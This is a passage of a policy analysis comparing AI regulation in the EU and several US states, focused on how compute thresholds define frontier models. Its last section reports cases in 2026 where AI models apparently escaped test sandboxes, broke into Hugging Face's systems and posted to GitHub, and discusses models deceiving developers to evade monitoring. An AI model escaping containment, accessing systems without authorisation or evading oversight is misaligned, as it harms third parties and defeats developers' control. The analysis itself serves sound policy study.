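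Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the law, and on 27 April a federal court blocked its enforcement during the case, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. The lawsuit may have added urgency, but lawmakers had been working on a revision since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, which also reports that the new bill had broad support from both parties. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* points to businesses' complaints about the old law's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments.

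The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old text and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It removes the term "high-risk", the duty of care, the risk programme and the yearly impact assessment. The law instead covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It drops legal services from the list of fields and narrows housing to buying or renting a home. Until 2030 the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

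PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the revision as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That is accurate for the duties, since people now get an explanation and a human review of adverse decisions. It is less accurate for which systems the law covers, because the 2024 law already based this on the decision rather than the kind of software. The new law leaves ordinary discrimination law in place and divides liability between developer and user according to fault. Holland & Knight (2026) highlight a provision that voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for its own discriminatory acts.

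The new trigger is also uncertain. A system's output "materially influences" a decision only if it affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor. In August the attorney general proposed draft rules with a low and a high version of that test (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in early October that the attorney general had scheduled a formal hearing on the rules for 26 October. The choice between the two versions could matter more than the change of label, because under a high threshold an employer might argue that a score was one consideration among many and that the law did not apply.

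### Virginia and Texas

In early 2025 Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094, which, like Colorado's law, would have imposed duties on developers and users of high-risk systems that make consequential decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March. He argued that existing laws already protected consumers from discrimination and that the bill would burden small firms and start-ups most.

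The first version of a broad Texas AI bill had a high-risk category, a duty of reasonable care and impact assessments. Its sponsor replaced it in March 2025 with House Bill 149, which became law that June. The final law has no high-risk class for private companies and instead bans certain intentional conduct, such as developing an AI system to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide or crime. Evidence that a system affects one group more harshly is not enough on its own to prove intent. A ban on intentional conduct is much easier for companies to comply with than rules on risky uses, because most discriminatory software probably results from carelessness.

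### A hiring tool under the laws

Suppose a developer sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. A company with 300 employees advertises a sales job, and 1,000 people apply. The software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 50 applications.

If the company is in Ireland, the tool is high-risk, because Annex III lists the filtering of applications. The exception for narrow tasks does not apply, because scoring applicants is profiling. From December 2027 the developer will have to examine its training data for bias, test the tool's accuracy, write instructions, assess the tool against the Act's requirements and put the CE mark on it before selling it. The company will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool and assign trained staff to oversee it. It will not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, a duty that falls mainly on public bodies and on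 firms that use AI for credit or for life and health insurance.

Under Colorado's 2024 law, the ranking would have been a substantial factor, because it helped the recruiter decide and could change the result. The developer could have sold the tool without an outside assessment first, but would have had to take reasonable care against discrimination and give the company enough information to assess the tool's impact. The company would have had to do that assessment every year, though an employer with fewer than 50 staff could have avoided it by meeting certain conditions, such as not training the tool on its own data. Rejected applicants would have had a right to the main reasons and a chance to appeal.

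The 2026 law still covers the tool, since the definition expressly mentions ranking and scoring. The company must warn applicants about the tool and, if it rejects them, explain the tool's role within 30 days. An applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who has authority to change the decision and must not simply accept the score. The law does not require anyone to check beforehand whether the tool favours men.

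The laws differ more in how they treat random errors. If a software error gave a score of zero to one application in ten at random, the EU's accuracy requirement would cover it. The duty of care in Colorado's 2024 law would not have, because the error disfavours no protected group, although the applicants could have appealed. Colorado's 2026 law gives them much the same help if they ask for a review.

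### A dangerous general-purpose model

The hacking model with 200 customers from the earlier example is not a high-risk system in the EU, because no entry in Annex III covers breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a pathogen. The annex lists purposes that a provider might openly intend. For example, AI software for running a power grid's safety controls is high-risk, but a model that helps a criminal shut the grid down is not. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the existing eight areas. The AI Act deals with such a model through its separate tier for models with systemic risk.

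A general-purpose model can still become part of a high-risk system when someone gives it a new purpose. If a company turned the hacking model into a tool for ranking job applicants, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, but those duties would concern hiring. The Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems would make the company protect the tool from attack, but would not address the model's ability to attack others.

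Colorado's laws are even less useful for AI safety. The 2024 law excluded cybersecurity software from the high-risk class unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. It excluded chatbots on the same condition, provided that their terms of use prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. For an ordinary chatbot, the main duty would have been to tell people that they were talking to a machine, where this was not obvious. The 2026 law excludes chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions, provided that their terms of use forbid using them for such decisions. A model that gives expert help with biological weapons could meet both of these conditions.

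Colorado's legislators briefly considered general-purpose models. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), which a Senate committee adopted on 24 April 2024, defined such a model much as the AI Act does, as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other products. Eight days later the Senate adopted a new version of the bill, and the definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024) no longer included the category. Keeping it would not have closed the gap, because the committee's version required developers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but not to test whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

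## Frontier model: how a compute threshold moved from a presidential order to state law

Colorado's legislators left general-purpose models out of their law. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most capable of these models, which they call "frontier models". Policy researchers had used the term for models that might be dangerous. All three states set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure. The number comes from a presidential order that is no longer in force.

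### From dangerous capability to a number

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, powerful hacking, and escaping human control through deception.

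The definition uses "could" to include models not yet known to be dangerous. Developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, so a definition limited to models known to be dangerous would apply too late for any precautions during training. The definition excludes narrow models, such as a system that designs toxic compounds, on the view that more targeted rules should deal with them.

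The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for binding law, and an appendix weighed ways to sharpen it. A regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities, or could cover only models likely to outperform those already shown to be safe. The simplest option was a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million at the time. The paper recommended none of these options outright, but suggested that exempting models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would assure small and academic developers that the rules did not apply to them.

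The authors also foresaw that better algorithms would make a fixed threshold outdated. They suggested a formula that would lower it as models' test results improved, much as American law adjusts some dollar amounts for inflation. None of the laws described below has such a formula.

### The presidential order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covers much the same models as the term "frontier model" but calls them "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). In export control, "dual-use" describes goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can shape parts for cars or missiles. The order applied the term to a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to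 security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The borrowed term "dual-use" suits the first two, because the same knowledge of biology or software serves good and bad purposes. It suits the third badly, because a model that escapes control can do harm without anyone choosing to misuse it. The definition sensibly included models whose developers had added safeguards against dangerous use, so the order classified models by what they could do if the safeguards failed.

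Nobody knew how to test a model against this definition in 2023. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, companies had to report:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI and fast enough connections between its machines.

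A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. The model thresholds are total numbers of operations, while the cluster threshold is a rate in operations per second. Press reports sometimes confused the two, as when KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) described the model threshold as a number of operations per second.

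The order did not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) cites Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who attended a briefing where an administration official said the number was meant to miss existing models and catch most of the next generation. The research group Epoch estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4, then the most capable public model, with a fifth of the threshold, and that training compute was doubling every six months. At that pace, the largest training runs would cross the threshold in about fourteen months.

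The drafters chose a threshold, 10^26 operations, that marked a generation of models. They had no evidence that models become dangerous at that level, and did not claim to. Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for capability. The threshold did not need to be much better than that for a temporary rule about who should send reports to the government.

### A reporting duty under a Korean War statute

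Biden could not create a licensing system for AI by himself, so he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing the largest models. In September it proposed a permanent rule.

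In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the bureau had to justify asking about AI safety under a statute about military supply. It reasoned that defence manufacturers would build these models into aircraft, intelligence equipment and security software, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and how well their developers protected them from theft. It also argued that the country had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. This reasoning was somewhat indirect, but it covered most of the questions a safety regulator would want to ask.

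The bureau kept the 10^26 threshold, noting that it exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months, then answered its questions within 30 days. The bureau put the total work at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies had shared it equally.

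The proposal also specified how to count operations, which could decide whether a model was covered. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, and the bureau would have counted each such step as two operations. A developer that counted each step as one would report 0.7 × 10^26 operations for a model that had used 1.4 × 10^26 by the bureau's count.

The rule never became final. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Three days later, in an order on AI policy published in the Federal Register, he told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. By then, state legislators had already copied the compute threshold.

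### California's first attempt

In August 2024 California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which aimed to prevent AI models from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have applied to any "covered model", meaning one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have priced the computing at average market rates for rented machines. Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

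The cost test seemed like a second safeguard for small companies, but it would also have raised the effective compute threshold as computing got cheaper. In 2023 the two tests covered roughly the same models, because 10^26 operations cost about $100 million. If the price of computing then halved, a developer would need 2 × 10^26 operations to spend that much, doubling the effective threshold. Better algorithms, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the number of operations, but not the dollar amount, which would have risen with inflation.

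The bill would have required much more than reporting. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. From 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing the harms listed in the bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

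Newsom's first point is sound, and Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar one. He suggested a test based on the setting instead, which resembles the EU's list of high-risk uses. Both would miss the hacking model with 200 customers.

### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill kept the vetoed bill's compute threshold but dropped its cost test. A separate test of company revenue determines which developers take on the heavier duties.

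The legislators conceded the objection about smaller models. One of the law's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". In Frederick Schauer's terms, the rule is deliberately under-inclusive. The duties changed most after the veto. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report, but it does not require audits or a shutdown capability, or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

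New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53. The Act used the same two tests as the vetoed California bill. It also covered a smaller model trained on a frontier model's outputs, a process called distillation, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 aligned it with California's law.

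Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, and the Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as SB 53.

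The table compares the definitions. It gives the RAISE Act as legislators passed it in 2025, before the amendments.

| | Number of operations | What compute counts | Cost test | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not specified; the 2024 proposal counted fine-tuning as training | None | No separate rule |
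| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | More than 10^26, or at least 3 × 10^25 spent on fine-tuning a covered model | Training, with fine-tuning of a covered model measured separately | More than $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | No separate rule |
| California SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | None for the model | No separate rule |
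| New York RAISE Act (as passed in 2025) | More than 10^26 | Training | More than $100 million | Covered if made from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | More than 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | None for the model | No separate rule |

Like the EU's guidelines, SB 53 counts compute from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the initial run and 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model in California, although neither stage crossed the threshold alone.

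SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 when a company other than the original developer does the later training. Suppose a firm takes a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and uses another 4 × 10^25, costing $15 million, to make it better at hacking. Under SB 1047 the firm would have become the developer of a new covered model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, so the firm would appear to have no duties under it. The firm would also fall outside the top tier of the EU's AI Act, because it used less than a third of the original compute.

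Distillation creates a similar gap because the student model may need little compute of its own, and SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. The EU's count is somewhat wider, since it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

The states also left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. SB 53 and the Illinois law cover only foundation models designed for general output, so neither covers a specialised model for designing viruses, however much compute its developer uses. Anderljung and colleagues had also excluded narrow models, but they assumed that other rules would cover them. The order supplied such a rule, at least for reporting, until it was revoked.

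### From reports to safety plans

Biden's order required developers who crossed the 10^26 threshold to answer the government's questions. SB 53 requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions on them, among other things. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model theft that leads to injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

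Developers above the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The plan must explain how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds to such a risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses only internally. The Digital Services Act cannot cover this danger, but the state law can because its compute threshold includes models with no public users.

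The harm these laws address is much closer to the researchers' original concern than anything in the EU's platform rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Illinois uses nearly the same definition.

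Illinois imposes the most extensive duties of the three states. Its bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit, and puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states' laws together as essentially a national framework.

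Errors in the threshold now have more serious consequences. When the only duty was to report, covering a harmless model wasted some staff time, and missing a dangerous one left officials less well informed. If the state laws miss a dangerous model, its developer does not have to report incidents or include the model in its safety plan, however large the developer's revenue. The threshold is also harder to change. Biden's order instructed the Commerce Department to update it regularly, but California and Illinois wrote the number into their statutes.

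A fixed compute threshold also makes the word "frontier" less accurate over time. Anderljung and colleagues described frontier models as a changing category, and some of them would have defined it relative to the models already in use. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of the models above the threshold in 2030 will probably be well behind the best models of that time.

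### The case for counting operations

Defenders of the threshold mostly agreed that it was crude but argued that the alternatives were worse. Their best argument is that developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas they can't test capabilities until there is a model to test. Some precautions, such as protecting a model from theft during training, have to begin before then, and a compute estimate can trigger them.

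Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, told reporters in 2024 that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". Compute is a count of additions and multiplications, so two people with the same records and counting rules should reach nearly the same figure. The results of capability tests depend on which questions the testers ask and how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities.

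Another argument for the threshold is Heim and Koessler's point that compute is hard to game. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst, objected in Henshall's article that the threshold could encourage companies to build equally good models with less compute, especially if reporting exposed trade secrets. His objection was mostly a prediction in 2023, but it is stronger now that better algorithms have allowed some developers to reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those companies had commercial reasons to use less compute, so the law can miss their models even if nobody is trying to evade it.

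The strongest evidence for the threshold was that it spared small developers. A company that could spend $100 million on one training run could afford lawyers and safety staff, and the Commerce Department found no significant effect on small businesses. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, defended the threshold as a way to exclude models that had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and that evidence suggested could not cause critical harm. His argument was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it needs rechecking whenever smaller models improve.

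Samuel Hammond, an economist who generally favours light regulation, argued in a comment reproduced in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that the threshold "*is* the light-touch approach". He predicted that many people would prefer to regulate only the uses of AI. Rules on uses affect every business that adopts AI, from hospitals to estate agents, whereas the threshold at first affected at most 15 companies.

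Neither Biden's order nor SB 1047 capped compute. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected that curing cancer might take a model above the threshold, which would be a strong argument against a cap. The developer of such a model would have had to send reports under the order, and test the model and prepare safeguards under the bill. Whether that burden was justified depends more on these duties than on where the threshold was set.

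The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a more serious criticism in July 2024, arguing that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk. Hooker was one of the 24 people listed on the 2023 paper, although listed authors did not necessarily endorse all of it. The paper showed that compute goes with broader and better capabilities, and inferred that it also goes with dangerous ones. The inference is plausible, but it does not identify any particular number as the point where danger begins. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, added that widely used products could do great harm without reaching the threshold, a concern closer to the one behind the EU's platform rules.

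Both sides in 2024 expected officials to revise the number. LawAI, a legal research institute, took this position in its comments on a draft report by the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto. It agreed that compute thresholds, combined with other measures, were preferable for the time being to thresholds based on the developer. But it warned that any such number would become obsolete, and said legislators should make definitions quick and easy to update.

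The federal government has since gone back to defining the category by capability. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) includes a section on releasing frontier models securely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials will use classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". Crowell & Moring note that the order contains no compute threshold.

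A good test of this kind would catch the hacking model with 200 customers, however little compute its developer had used. But the method lacks much of what defenders of the threshold valued, because a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will qualify and outsiders cannot check a classified test. The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. In the three states, that model would count as a frontier model if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

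## What the compute threshold missed in 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first serious test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The state said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used too little training compute to count as frontier models in California. The two cases raised problems with the law's definitions of an incident and a model, respectively.

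### When a developer has to report

A developer must report an event to the state only if the event satisfies both definitions. The model must be a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes incident reporting as a duty of any frontier developer, whereas most of the law's requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

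The event must also be a "critical safety incident". The statute recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

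KPMG's *State AI safety laws CA and NY* (2026) finds much the same definition in New York's law, so the result for the company would have been the same there.

### Which definition excluded the breach

The state's finding, as Pho reports it, could refer to either definition. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the models were above 10^26, because developers rarely publish training totals. But according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI has also since discussed the problem as one about frontier models. The incident definition is therefore a much more likely obstacle.

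Nobody reported a death or an injury, which rules out the two categories that depend on one. The conduct fits the catastrophic category well. According to Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025), the law's list of dangerous conduct includes a cyberattack without human oversight and evading the control of a developer, and the breach involved both. But the harm did not reach the scale required by the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

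That leaves deception. The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exclusion did not apply, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state would still have needed to find that the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe, and a model can escape a test by exploiting a flaw without deceiving anyone.

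The state's later proposals also point to the incident definition. On 18 November 2026 the governor's office published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), includes wider incident reporting among its recommendations.

The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have treated the breach differently. Its definition of a safety incident covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong. Pho reports that by September he was saying the governor should have chosen the original bill.

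A definition that requires injuries fits badly with SB 53's purpose. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's approach as gathering evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An escape that hurts nobody is good evidence of this kind, and aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

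The state lost little in this case because both companies disclosed the breach and OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. The governor's office now refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped their tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. KQED asks how many companies have had such incidents and kept quiet, since no law requires them to tell the public. Even a report under SB 53 would go only to officials, and the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law.

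Leaving tests out of the definition makes sense because developers often provoke bad behaviour deliberately. If they had to report every case, officials would have more reports than they could read, and developers might test less. But this reasoning covers only behaviour that stays inside the test, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test.

### What the two companies proposed

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

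That definition would include the Hugging Face breach, because it depends on what the conduct could do and does not require an injury. It is also narrow, as OpenAI intended. KQED reports that one day before disclosing the breach, OpenAI said that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Posting to a public site need not compromise anyone's secrets, so OpenAI's definition might not cover that escape. It could also exclude a model that shut down a company's computers without reading anything on them.

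Anthropic had published its own definition in June, before the breach, in a framework for regulating advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) improves on SB 53 by dropping the requirement that a theft of model weights cause injury. But it still requires death or bodily injury for loss of control, and it keeps the exclusion for tests, so it would have covered the Hugging Face breach no better than SB 53 does.

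### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

Anthropic's disclosure concerned the other definition. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. He added that many used considerably less and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same on social media and clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training. This matters because California counts those stages too.

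Anthropic did not give a total for each model. "Most" means some may be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while several earlier Opus models used less. Without totals, nobody outside the company can say which Claude models California's law covers, or how far below the threshold the others are.

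One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the duties to publish a report on release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models, so Anthropic could release a model below the threshold that leads the world in some dangerous skill, and California would require neither report. Anthropic can still publish test results, but a company could lawfully choose not to.

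Correcting SB 53's compute threshold would not correct its definition of an incident, or vice versa. The table shows whether a developer would have to report each of two events, at two amounts of training compute, under SB 53 and under two possible changes to it. One change lowers the threshold to 10^25. The other adds OpenAI's definition of an incident but keeps 10^26.

| Event | SB 53 today | Threshold of 10^25 | OpenAI's incident definition added |
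|---|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations breaks into a company and reads its files; nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |
| A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations does the same | No | No | No |
| A developer loses control of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and one person is injured | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same happens with a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes | No |

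Only both changes together would cover the second event. If the Claude figures are a guide, it is also a realistic one.

### Why the threshold covers less each year

A fixed number of operations becomes a less reliable measure of a model's capabilities over time, mainly because algorithms improve. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

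Reinforcement learning also weakens the connection between compute and danger. California and the EU both count its operations, but a developer can concentrate them on one skill. Suppose two companies each use 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 10^25 for reinforcement learning. One rewards its model for polite customer service and the other for finding flaws in software. Both totals are 9 × 10^25, and the law treats the models alike.

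Researchers have looked for a measure that would not drift as algorithms improve. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories could agree not to go below a given loss until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. Loss has an advantage over compute because a better algorithm lowers it even if the number of operations stays the same. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. Its drawback as the basis for a limit is that it does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so the two companies in the example above could have identical losses.

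Distillation adds to the drift, because SB 53 ignores the compute that went into the teacher model. None of the definitions counts the compute used after training either, when a user can pay for a model to reason for longer or attempt a task many times. If a model finds a working way into a computer system on 2 percent of its attempts, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Repeated attempts work well for hacking, because an attacker can see at once whether one has succeeded, but badly for tasks where checking an answer is as hard as finding it. The safety of a model therefore depends partly on its users' budgets, which no training threshold can measure.

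### Sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many tests of AI ability on a common scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency improves 216-fold (6 × 6 × 6) in three years, so a developer in 2026 could match a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 with about 4.6 × 10^23. The next table also shows the result at a slower, threefold rate, chosen only for comparison.

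| Years after 2023 | Operations needed at sixfold a year | Operations needed at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. At the same prices, 4.6 × 10^23 operations would cost about $460,000, and computing has become cheaper since. On these figures, a modestly funded start-up could now train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2023, while staying far below the threshold.

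The calculation assumes that the sixfold rate held steady for all three years and applies equally to large and small training runs, neither of which is certain. It also assumes that dangerous skills follow general ability, though a developer may improve one much faster than the other. The slower, threefold rate in the table gives a result eight times higher, but even at that rate the threshold is now 27 times too high if it is meant to mark a fixed level of ability.

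It is debatable whether the threshold should mark a fixed level. Wiener defended it in 2024 as a way to leave out models that had already proved unable to cause critical harm. On that view, years of experience with a given level of ability, and better defences against it, can justify exempting models at that level, so the threshold should rise as the best models improve. This argument works for abilities that have turned out to be harmless, but not for the Claude models, because some of them advanced the frontier and nobody had years of experience with those.

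### What the forecasts expected

In 2025 the main worry about the threshold was the opposite, that regulators would have to supervise a growing number of unremarkable models. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 operations and 45 to 148 would be above 10^26. They expected each year to add more models than the year before.

In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the higher threshold of 10^26. In the summer of 2026 Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful. If a handful means five, the number would have to grow ninefold in about two and a half years to reach even the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range. This is possible, since they expected growth to speed up. But growth has been slow so far, and even these low counts may be too high, given what Kaplan writes about public estimates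 of Claude's compute.

The forecast for 10^25 is harder to check. Kumar and Manning's starting figure of about 30 models in April 2025 also came from outside estimates. Anthropic's disclosure casts less doubt on that forecast and on the EU's threshold, because many models that turn out to have used less than 10^26 operations will still be above 10^25. The EU's top tier may well include most of the Claude models that California's definition leaves out.

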